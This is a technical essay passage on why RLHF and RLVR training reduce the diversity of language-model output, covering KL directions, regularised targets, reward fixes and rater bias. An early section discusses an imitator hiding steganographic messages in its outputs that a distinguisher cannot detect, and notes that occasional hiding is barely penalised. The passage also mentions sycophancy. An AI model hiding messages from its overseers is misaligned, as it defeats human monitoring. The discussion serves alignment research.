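When η was zero, leaving only the approximate reverse part, the text degenerated. Zhang and colleagues had expected this, because reverse cross-entropy alone leads to one fixed text per prompt.

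### Imitators and judges

AI safety researchers arrived at a similar contrast by asking how to train a machine to imitate a person. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on a website that hosted early writing about AI alignment, compares two methods. In the first, an imitator answers a question, and it scores points if a second system, the distinguisher, mistakes its answer for a human's. In the second, "retrodiction", the imitator gives a probability distribution over answers, and its score is the log probability it gave to the human's actual answer. Averaged over many questions, this score is minus the cross-entropy CE(H, M), so maximising it minimises the forward KL.

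Each method catches a failure that the other may miss. Suppose people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given, but the imitator cannot. A distinguisher can expose the imitator by checking each grid. A retrodiction score is harder to interpret because the entropy of human answers is unknown, so a low score may mean either that the imitator is poor or that human answers are hard to predict.

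Suppose people answer a request with photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photographs with hidden messages in the pixels. If the distinguisher cannot detect the messages, the imitator still gets full marks, because the distinguisher can penalise only the differences it detects.

Arbital lists "no steganography problem" as an advantage of retrodiction. Steganography is the hiding of messages in innocent-looking material. Retrodiction does heavily penalise an imitator that hides a message in every photograph, because that imitator would give the human photographs very low probability. The penalty is much smaller if the imitator hides messages only occasionally. By the formula for how much nonsense adds to the forward KL, hiding messages in 1% of photographs and otherwise matching people exactly adds only about 0.01 nats.

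A longer version of the proposal, *A possible training procedure for human imitators*, replaces the distinguisher with a system that predicts a human's answer one bit at a time. The system is rewarded using a proper scoring rule, under which it does best by giving its true probabilities. This is close to how developers now pre-train language models. According to the proposal, predicting each bit may take more computation than producing an answer that looks human. A commenter on the proposal observes that training for approval has a problem analogous to hidden messages.

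Lack of variety is also hard to detect from individual answers. A rater with fixed standards who likes A will like it just as much the thousandth time. A distinguisher that learns alongside the imitator can do better if it learns that the imitator always gives A, because it can then attribute every B and C to a person and every A to the imitator. In the four-answer example, with human and imitated answers equally common, it would be right 75% of the time.

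Whether this works depends on the strength of the distinguisher. Earlier work found that weak discriminators cannot detect mode collapse, while powerful ones overfit. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2018) proves that a discriminator designed to be strong against a particular family of generators can avoid both problems. Successful training then brings the generator close to the true distribution, so it cannot drop modes. Such a discriminator compares the generator's whole distribution with the data, whereas an RLHF reward model scores one response at a time, against a standard that usually stays fixed during training.

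This literature also includes a case of misspecification in which the direction of the KL hardly matters. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, from a blog by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a person who stacks blocks in three seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks them over on the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, which the person never takes, but it can knock them over just as the person does. A robot that always fails has a reverse KL of −log 0.05, or 3.0 nats, while any chance of a slow success makes the divergence infinite, so the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

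Swapping the direction of the divergence would not help. The robot can never stack the blocks in three seconds, so its forward KL is infinite whatever it does. If it could succeed that fast once in a million attempts, it would minimise the forward KL by always trying to, and failing the rest of the time. The useful behaviour, slow success, is outside the human distribution, and minimising the KL in either direction does not encourage it.

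Christiano's proposed remedy, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, changes the human distribution instead of the divergence. The human still has to complete the task, but tries to make an evaluator mistake the work for the AI's, while the AI tries to pass as the human. In the block example, the person would learn to stack the blocks slowly, and the robot could then imitate a successful attempt. The method works only for tasks that both can do in some indistinguishable way, so it would fail if the human could only walk and the AI could only crawl.

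### Does approval track human probability?

Technical writers often state the contrast in terms of KL directions. The Princeton slides pair forward KL with imitation and reverse KL with learning from feedback, and Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draws the same distinction between mass-covering and mode-seeking methods. Alignment writers have tended to describe the contrast without KL terms. *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that imitation reproduces whatever is in the training data, including human vices, while training for approval produces sycophancy. Its example of imitation is Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Its example of sycophancy is OpenAI's GPT-4o.

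The imitation half of the post is consistent with forward KL, since a model that covers human text also covers the jealousy and spite in it. Reverse KL from H explains sycophancy poorly. If raters rewarded answers according to how likely a person would be to write them, a model that flattered users far more than people do would lose reward. Sycophancy makes more sense if raters reward what they like to hear, which is a different quantity from log H.

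Huszár's second assumption, that observers know the true distribution, is also doubtful. *Humanline* (ICLR 2026) models human judgement with prospect theory, a theory from behavioural economics which holds that people systematically misperceive probabilities. It proves that the clipping step in common reinforcement learning algorithms, which was introduced to stabilise training, reproduces one such distortion. If observers judge by a distorted distribution, then even Huszár's complete objective, with its entropy term, is optimised by that distribution instead of H. If observers think some human answers are rarer than they are, the model would also produce those answers too rarely.

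### Are language models too limited?

The other assumption is that a language model resembles the single Gaussian. For text, the gap between two peaks might contain answers that begin as a refusal and end by complying. A model that generates one token at a time can avoid most of these, because the first few tokens can determine whether the answer refuses or complies, and later tokens can stay consistent with them. The model can therefore cover both modes without putting much probability between them. Large language models surely fail to match H in many ways, but they seem less likely than a Gaussian to fail in this way.

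*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared forward and reverse KL in simulations of models with one and two Gaussians. The target had an old peak, representing what a model already knows, and a new peak, representing a task it has to learn. The model's overlap with each peak was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A single Gaussian that started on the old peak behaved roughly as the usual picture predicts. When its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. With two Gaussians, the order reversed. For the same gain, the model lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL, while that overlap stayed largely intact under reverse KL. Lambert now teaches the usual intuition with the warning that it assumes a model with one mode.

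The reversal does not show that reverse KL covers a distribution better than forward KL. In these simulations, the data for forward training came only from the new peak, so nothing in the loss rewarded keeping the old one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for a similar model with two Gaussians, that forward KL on new data alone has its only minimum where the old peak has zero weight, even though the model can represent that peak perfectly. The reverse objective in the same analysis has a target that includes both peaks, so the comparison changes the target as well as the direction of the divergence.

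Chen, Razin and colleagues also trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that reinforcement learning damaged performance on other tasks less than supervised fine-tuning did. This is evidence about retained skills, but a model could keep every skill and still give only one kind of answer to each prompt.

The evidence closest to the original claim comes from *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL*. In early pre-training experiments, the post's author and a collaborator accidentally minimised reverse KL instead of forward KL. The models quickly collapsed. Compared with forward-trained models, they produced texts that were much more alike and had a lower reverse KL and a higher forward KL. The two researchers also found that reinforcement learning tended to collapse to one mode even when its target was the same as in pre-training. The post gives no figures for either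 result, but both suggest that direction can matter when the target stays fixed.

Misspecification may not fully explain the loss of coverage. Training on the reverse KL usually uses samples from the current model, which may not include a rare mode. With 64 samples per step, a mode that makes up 1% of the model's output is absent from 53% of steps, and one that makes up 0.1% is absent from 94%. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* identifies this as a way for on-policy training to lose an old mode that its objective would preserve. In the paper's analysis, mixing stored examples of the old mode into the batches fixes the problem without changing the objective.

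## The view that the target of training decides coverage, not the direction

Sampling can lose a mode that the training objective would preserve. A rival view is that the objective often wouldn't preserve it, because the distribution that optimises the objective already puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. If so, a larger model or a better optimiser would only match that distribution more closely. To assess this view, we need to know what the distribution is.

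### What penalised RLHF optimises

For one prompt, the RLHF objective written out in full is

J(M) = Σ M(x) r(x) − β Σ M(x) log( M(x) / M0(x) )

Define a new distribution, G, by multiplying the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with its reward:

G(x) = M0(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of M0(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities in G add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(G(x)/M0(x)) + β log Z. When we substitute this for r(x) in the objective, the M0 terms cancel and leave

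J(M) = β log Z − β D_KL(M||G)

The first term does not depend on M. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL to G, and the best possible model is G itself.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this result as an update of beliefs in which M0 is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and G is the posterior. On this reading, a developer chooses which distribution to aim for and, separately, how to approximate it, and either choice can go wrong. Korbak and colleagues thought the penalty explained why RLHF keeps much of the original model's variety, but later researchers used the same formula to explain why RLHF loses much of it.

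### Three reverse divergences

"Reverse KL" can mean three things in discussions of RLHF. D_KL(M||H) measures departure from human text and is Huszár's complete objective, but RLHF never computes it. D_KL(M||M0) is the penalty, one of the two terms in J. D_KL(M||G) is the whole objective, apart from the factor β and a constant.

The four-answer example shows how much they can differ. Let M0 be Model 1, which answers A, B and C in the human proportions but produces nonsense (N) 10% of the time. Suppose β is 0.01 and the rewards are 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and C, and 0 for N.

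| Model | Reverse KL to H | Reverse KL to M0 | Reverse KL to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of H | 0 | 0.105 | 4.31 |
| M0, with no further training | infinite | 0 | 13.7 |
| Always A | 0.693 | 0.799 | 0.00005 |

Each column has its lowest value in a different row. With these rewards, RLHF would train M0 to always answer A, and would do the same to a model that already matched people perfectly.

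### How rewards and β shape the target

The next table gives G itself. In the second column, A, B and C all have a reward of 1. In the last three columns, A has a reward of 1.0, and B and C each have 0.9. N always has a reward of 0.

| | M0 | Equal rewards, β = 0.1 | Unequal, β = 1 | Unequal, β = 0.1 | Unequal, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 50% | 50.3% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| B | 27% | 30% | 27.3% | 16.1% | 0.003% |
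| C | 18% | 20% | 18.2% | 10.8% | 0.002% |
| N | 10% | 0.0005% | 4.1% | 0.0007% | practically 0 |

With equal rewards, G is almost exactly H. The same factor, exp(1/0.1) or about 22,000, multiplies the probabilities of all three human answers, so their proportions stay the same while the nonsense nearly disappears. Training would correct a fault left by pre-training without losing any coverage, even though it minimises a reverse KL. This depends on M0 already having A, B and C in the human proportions, since G keeps the proportions in M0.

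A reward gap of 0.1 has a large effect when β is small. If the scores come straight from a reward model like InstructGPT's, a gap of 0.1 means labellers would prefer A to B in about 52.5% of comparisons, which is odds of 1.105 to 1. G multiplies the ratio of A to B in M0 by those odds raised to the power 1/β. The multiplier is 1.105 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it is 22,000, so the model would almost never give B even though labellers are nearly indifferent.

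*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that if M0 gives every answer a nonzero probability, so does G, and infers that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability is a very weak guarantee. At β = 0.01, B and C together have a probability of about one in 22,000, so few users would see either.

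In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove that the best answer's share exceeds any given level short of 100% once the ratio of the reward gap to β passes a finite threshold. They prove this for both KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties. In the four-answer example, A's share reaches 99% when the ratio is about 4.6, which corresponds to a β of about 0.022 if the reward gap is 0.1.

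### The case that the objective is designed to collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) made the fullest case that the target determines coverage, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Instead of the usual single Gaussian, they fitted a distribution with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, and it matched a target with several peaks under either direction of KL divergence. If a language model is similarly flexible, its coverage depends on whether the target has several peaks.

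They find two common situations in which it does not. One is when rewards are unequal and β is small. If two answers are equally likely under M0 but their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the higher-reward answer is about 10^43 times as likely under G. They tested the prediction on a toy vocabulary of 100 tokens, training the probabilities directly for 3,000 steps. The trained distribution collapsed onto the token with the highest reward when β was small. A large β covered the good tokens better but left more probability on bad ones.

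The other situation is typical of RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward. Equal rewards cancel when we compare two correct answers, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under G as under M0. If M0 gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does a perfectly trained model. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely, but it doesn't change the ratio between correct ones.

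When a rare answer has a higher reward than a common one, β determines which is more likely after training. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the common mode had a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7% per token, while the rare mode had a reward of 1.0 and a probability of about 0.26%. The formula predicts that the two modes are equally likely at β = 0.132, and the trained distribution did switch from the common mode to the rare one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the rare mode would be about ten billion times as likely as the common one.

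Reversing the direction of the penalty does not turn RLHF into forward-KL training. If the penalty is D_KL(M0||M), the best possible model becomes

G_fwd(x) = β M0(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward term still averages over the model's own outputs, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases such as constant rewards, the combined gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. To minimise the forward KL to G, a developer would need samples from G to train on with the ordinary next-token loss. Some methods approximate this by sampling from the model, keeping the answers with high rewards and fine-tuning on them.

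The forward penalty also leaves the ratios between equally rewarded answers unchanged, so it does not help a rare correct answer either. It does make a difference when rewards are unequal. In the four-answer example at β = 0.01, G_fwd gives A 95.6%, B 2.6%, C 1.7% and N 0.1%. A still dominates, but B and C together have 4.3% instead of 0.005%. The drawback is that one answer in a thousand is nonsense.

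The October 2025 version of the paper says that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities "rather than the type of KL". The calculation above suggests this claim is too strong when β is fixed. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, is more careful. It says that the penalty determines both the target's shape and the divergence that training minimises, and that both kinds of penalty tend to produce concentrated targets under common settings.

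### The "1 or 2" experiment

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. The prompt asked for 1 or 2, picked uniformly at random, and a program gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. Most runs learned the format and earned nearly the full reward, but all except one collapsed into producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model was already more likely to produce.

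The formula for G explains why training did not balance the two numbers, but it explains why one of them disappeared only if the original model hardly ever produced it. G also can't make 2 more likely than 1 when M0 makes 1 more likely, so the minority of runs that settled on 2 must have missed the target. The experiment is therefore also evidence that the path of training affects the result. The path becomes more important when there is no penalty.

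### Changing the target

If the target is the problem, changing the rewards can fix it. GX-Chen and colleagues call their correction Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer chooses a threshold for a good answer and, among the good answers in each batch, takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Rewards below the threshold stay the same. Every good answer x instead receives

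r(z) + β log( M0(z) / M0(x) )

Good answers that are rarer under M0 get larger bonuses, which exactly cancel their lower reference probabilities in G. In the four-answer example with a threshold of 0.9 and β = 0.1, A keeps its reward of 1.0, while B's rises to 1.051 and C's to 1.092. The new target gives A, B and C a probability of one third each.

This restores coverage but not the proportions of human text. The cancellation applies to exact strings, so a kind of answer that can be worded in many ways gets a larger total share than one that can be worded in only a few. MARA also removes the penalty for being improbable under M0 from any output above the threshold. If the reward model wrongly scores a strange text above the threshold, the penalty no longer keeps that text's probability low.

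In the "1 or 2" task, many runs with MARA produced the two numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user prompts. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set and scored them with a second reward model. GRPO and RLOO, in the table below, are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that compare several answers to the same prompt.

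| Training | Reward from the second model | Distinct kinds of answer out of 10 | Diversity of meaning (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA had the highest rewards and the most distinct answers. But the standard errors on the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so most of the differences between methods on that measure could be chance. On the embedding measure, which compares the meanings of the ten answers, MARA did no better than ordinary training, and every trained model was less diverse than the base model. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct answers by only about 0.1 here, so there was little diversity for MARA to recover.

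The gains were also small in drug discovery, where a model that writes chemical formulas had 10,000 reward evaluations to find good molecules. On one task, MARA found an average of 6,834 unique molecules that scored above the lower of two quality thresholds, compared with 6,569 for the existing method. The two methods scored about the same on a measure of how widely the molecules differ in structure, with MARA slightly lower in some cases. The theory of the training target is much better established than the practical value of MARA.

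Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, change the penalty's reference model rather than the reward. They multiply M0(x) by a guide function q(x), so G becomes proportional to q(x) M0(x) exp(r(x)/β). This is equivalent to adding β log q(x) to the reward. MARA requires identifying the good answers first, while the guide function uses signals such as the model's uncertainty about its next token, on the theory that high uncertainty often marks a point where the reasoning could go several ways. Lee and colleagues report that their method improved both pass@1 and pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks.

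### The case that reverse KL still causes collapse

Other researchers accept the formula for G but still blame the direction of the KL for the loss of variety. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that in RLVR the target can preserve the diversity of correct answers well, but the reverse KL leads the model to neglect much of it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the loss to the reverse KL's mode-seeking behaviour. The most detailed argument is in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* by Dymetman (2026), one of Kruszewski's co-authors.

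Dymetman considers rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If M0 is correct with probability a, then G is correct with probability

a exp(1/β) / ( 1 − a + a exp(1/β) )

To make 90% of the target's answers correct, a developer needs β = 0.23 if M0 is right 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the model and on the difficulty of the prompt. As β approaches zero, G approaches the filtered model, which is M0 with the wrong answers removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions. In the four-answer example with equal rewards, the filtered model is H.

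Dymetman regards the filtered model as the natural goal of RLVR, because no other distribution that is always correct has a lower reverse KL to M0. But training cannot minimise the reverse KL to the filtered model, because every language model gives wrong answers some probability, which makes the divergence infinite. Training with a positive β instead minimises the reverse KL to G, which is finite. As β shrinks, though, any difference in accuracy between two candidate models eventually outweighs any difference in how well they preserve M0. If the model being trained cannot represent the filtered model, training may then favour a narrow model that is nearly always correct over a broad one that is correct less often.

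Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct, and M0 produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained model predicts the last token from the middle one alone, without access to the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. In the filtered model, the other six correct sequences have about 49% of the probability.

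The same limited model can cover the correct sequences much better. When Dymetman minimised the forward KL from the filtered model, it fell to about 1.0 nats, compared with 6.3 for the model trained with a very small β. But the model with better coverage was correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than M0. The restriction still applied, so minimising forward KL preserved variety at the expense of most of the possible gain in accuracy.

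Misspecification also explains only part of the collapse in this example. A model that always begins and ends with 0 is correct whatever the middle token is, so it can produce 000, 010 and 020 in their original proportions. It gets the same reward as a model that always writes 000 but a smaller KL penalty, so it scores higher on the objective at every positive β. The restriction limits an always-correct model to at most three of the nine correct sequences, but the drop from three to one must come from the optimisation getting stuck at a worse solution.

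Dymetman reports that without the restriction, the model could represent the filtered model exactly, but gradient descent at small β still collapsed. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

### Where the two accounts disagree

GX-Chen and colleagues differ from Dymetman on two points. The first is what counts as a diverse target. GX-Chen and colleagues want all high-reward answers to have high probability, so an RLVR target that keeps M0's uneven proportions fails their standard but meets Dymetman's. If the aim is to cover human text, Dymetman's standard is closer, since people give some good answers more often than others. H itself would fail GX-Chen and colleagues' standard whenever a good answer is rare among people.

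The second question is whether a language model is flexible enough to match its target. Suppose M0 uses two methods equally often to solve a problem. The first method gives the correct answer 90% of the time and the second 80%. Correct answers have a reward of 1, wrong answers 0, and β is 0.01.

A fully flexible model can keep only the correct attempts, so G uses the methods in the ratio 90 to 80, or 53% and 47%. A more limited model might be able to choose a method but not predict which attempts will fail. Its best policy under the RLHF objective depends on the average reward of each method, and the 0.1 gap makes the first method 22,000 times as likely as the second. If the same model minimised the forward KL from G, it would use the methods 53% and 47% of the time, and 85% of its attempts would be correct, compared with 90% under the RLHF objective.

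The target is the same in all three cases. The direction makes no difference for the flexible model, as GX-Chen and colleagues say. For the limited model, it determines whether the second method is kept, as Dymetman and Kruszewski and colleagues say, and keeping it lowers accuracy by about five percentage points. Real models presumably fall in between, because they can learn to avoid some mistakes but can't predict all of them. Dymetman also cites proofs that, for some simple rules, no standard language model can match the filtered distribution exactly.

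One finding from RLVR suggests that the target of training doesn't explain everything. Dymetman cites several studies in which training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the base model's. With a positive β and rewards of 0 and 1, G gives every correct answer more probability than M0 does, so a model that matched G could not have a lower pass@k than M0 on any prompt it trained on. If pass@k falls below M0's on such a prompt, either the model doesn't match G or the developer has dropped the KL penalty.

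### When developers drop the penalty

At β = 0 there is no G, and the objective is the average reward. If one output has the highest reward, the best model always produces it, as in Huszár's case of approval alone. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, as in RLVR, every distribution over them earns the same average reward. A model that always gives one correct proof scores the same as one that gives a hundred different correct proofs, so the objective does not determine how much variety the model keeps.

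The learning process then decides it, and it tends to favour answers that are already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse gradient ascent on the average reward for a model with one adjustable score, or logit, per answer. The logarithm of the ratio between two answers, i and j, changes at the rate

M(i) a(i) − M(j) a(j)

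where a is an answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. In the four-answer example with equal rewards for A, B and C, the average reward starts at 0.9 and each good answer has an advantage of 0.1. A's term is 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 and B's is 0.027, so A gains on B even though their rewards are the same.

The drift slows as the nonsense disappears, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages shrink towards zero. By the time the nonsense has fallen to 0.2%, A has risen from 45% to about 75%, and it is still rising. With a penalty at β = 0.1, the target for A would have been 50%. Real language models share parameters between answers, so this simple equation does not predict their behaviour exactly. But it could explain runs like those in the "1 or 2" experiment, where one of two equally good answers vanished.

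Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each reward by the answer's current frequency, which removes the advantage of being common. The stable distribution is then proportional to reward. Like MARA, this would give A, B and C a third each rather than their shares in human text.

Developers have applied the penalty less strictly over time. Lambert describes how Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the KL from M0 and adjusted β automatically during training, raising it when the model had moved too far and lowering it when it had moved too little. Developers now usually fix β at a small value or omit the penalty. The open-source training library open-instruct uses β = 0.05, which would give A 88% in the four-answer example with unequal rewards. Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 do not keep a reference model.

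Published values of β are also hard to compare. Training code has to estimate the KL from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that developers do this in different ways. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL when its designers meant to use the reverse.

Lambert and colleagues tested the penalty in TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses during training less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. They were mainly worried that, in tasks with many steps, the model that generates the samples can drift from the model that learns from them, which destabilises training. Newer methods therefore limit how far the model may move from the version that produced the latest samples. That version changes throughout training, so the limit restrains each update without tying the final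 model to M0.

A model trained without a penalty does not necessarily collapse to a single answer. Lambert shows a run at β = 0 in which the reward climbed over about a million attempts while the KL from M0 rose and then fluctuated. Lambert also cites evidence that training on the model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. But a penalty does not guarantee stability. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Phi models with three algorithms, and with GRPO plus either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. In all five set-ups, accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to a loss of distinct reasoning strategies.

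## The view that raters and preference data narrow the output

The accounts based on the direction of the divergence and on the target both take the reward as given. Another view traces the narrowing to the people whose preferences shape the reward. If labellers cannot notice that an answer is missing, or slightly prefer familiar answers, the reward is narrow before training minimises any divergence.

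### What a rater can notice

In RLHF, a labeller compares a handful of outputs for one prompt, so a labeller who doesn't see a less common kind of answer has little reason to suspect that the model never gives it. If one person in ten would give that kind of answer, two human answers would both lack it 81% of the time, and nine would all lack it 39% of the time. Even a labeller who noticed that all nine outputs were alike could not record this, because the labels only rank outputs.

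*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) describes how human evaluation in general can miss a lack of variety in a model's output. Suppose people choose evenly among a set of good sentences, and a judge who knows the set but not the model has to guess whether a person or the model wrote each one. The judge will be wrong half the time whether the model chooses as people do or always repeats one sentence from the set.

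Their measure, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), adds the information the judge lacks. The best possible judge needs only two numbers for each sentence, H(x) and M(x), and should guess "human" when H(x) is larger. A program can compute M(x) from the model. To estimate H(x), Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers how typical each sentence was and averaged the ratings. For sentences from Reddit, these averages correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's frequency. A simple classifier then used the average rating and the model's length-adjusted log probability to guess whether a human or the model wrote the sentence.

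HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right. Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives a quality score. The diversity score is 1 plus HUSE minus the quality score.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the effect of sampling temperature. A lower temperature makes a model choose its most probable words more often. When they lowered it from 1.0 to 0.7 for a model that wrote headlines, quality rose from 0.58 to 0.92 while diversity fell from 0.95 to 0.34. HUSE, which combines the two scores, halved from 0.53 to 0.26. In a chat task, quality rose from 0.56 to 0.92 and diversity fell from 1.00 to 0.57. A developer who looked only at the quality ratings would have chosen the lower temperature in both tasks.

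These were small models from before RLHF, and the sampling method, rather than training, narrowed their output. But raters missed the loss of variety because they could not see it in the outputs they were shown, and the same limit applies to preference labels. Rater approval therefore does not penalise a narrow model. Whether it also favours one depends on what raters like.

### A preference for typical text

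Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it does. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like text more when it is familiar and easy to process, and they model the reward as

r(x) = u(x) + α log M0(x)

Here u(x) is the answer's real usefulness, and α measures how strongly raters favour typical text. The pre-trained model's log probability is a proxy for typicality. This is a weaker form of Huszár's assumption, because log probability is now only one part of what raters reward.

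They tested it on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher helpfulness rating.

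In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets, the labels in another were only partly human, and the comparison did not control for correctness. The HelpSteer test controls only for correctness. Clear, well-organised answers may be both more probable and more useful, so part of the estimated bias may be a reasonable judgement of quality.

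Putting this reward into the formula for G gives

G(x) ∝ M0(x)^(1 + α/β) exp( u(x)/β )

Among equally useful answers, G therefore sharpens M0's distribution, as lowering the temperature would. Suppose A, B and C from the four-answer example are equally useful and M0 gives them in the human proportions. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and G gives A 96.6% of the time, B 3.2% and C 0.2%.

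That calculation only works for very short answers, and its exponent greatly overstates the sharpening of long ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If every answer is 200 tokens long, the same bias gives an exponent of only 1.03. The bias could still matter. At β = 0.1, if an answer is one standard deviation more typical per token than its rival, its probability relative to its rival's would rise about 33-fold.

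### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling proposes a remedy of the same name that changes only the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with a probability. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. If asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but if asked for a distribution, its most typical reply is a list of different jokes with plausible probabilities.

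In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, on a measure that compares meanings. Human judges rated how much pairs of outputs differed on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. But a plain request for a list of jokes scored 2.93, so the probabilities added very little there.

Other tests leave it unclear whether the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain prompt covered 92.8% of the correct answers and Verbalized Sampling 77.6%. With Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that general-purpose models tended to match a population's responses more closely when they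 stated the distribution directly than when it was built from repeated samples. Models trained specifically on behavioural data tended to do better with repeated samples.

If a prompt can bring back missing answers, training has not erased them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by Tülu 3 70B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Diversity was 45.4% for the pre-trained model. With direct requests, it fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same G but trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With Verbalized Sampling, diversity stayed at about 30%, two-thirds of the original level.

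The same figures are evidence against typicality bias as the main cause, because most of the diversity was lost before the model had trained on any preference data. With direct requests, supervised fine-tuning removed 54% of the original diversity and DPO removed another 22%.

### When raters disagree

Output narrows partly because each rater has particular tastes and partly because many raters' tastes are combined. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured how consistently individual raters judge text and found an intraclass correlation of 0.241, where 1 is perfect agreement. A standard reward model has to give each answer a single score even when raters disagree.

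Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B and 49% prefer B to A. The reward model fits this split with a reward gap of log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. A small β magnifies this gap, as it did in the four-answer example. If M0 gives the two answers equally often, G gives A 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01.

With three or more answers, the one with the highest reward need not be the majority's choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a standard reward model fitted to disagreeing raters ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to an alternative. Suppose 51% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 49% rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to Y, but X wins only 51% of its comparisons, while Y wins 74.5% because everyone prefers Y to Z. Fitting the usual loss to these preferences gives Y a reward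 about 0.71 higher than X's. Optimising that reward at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 1,200.

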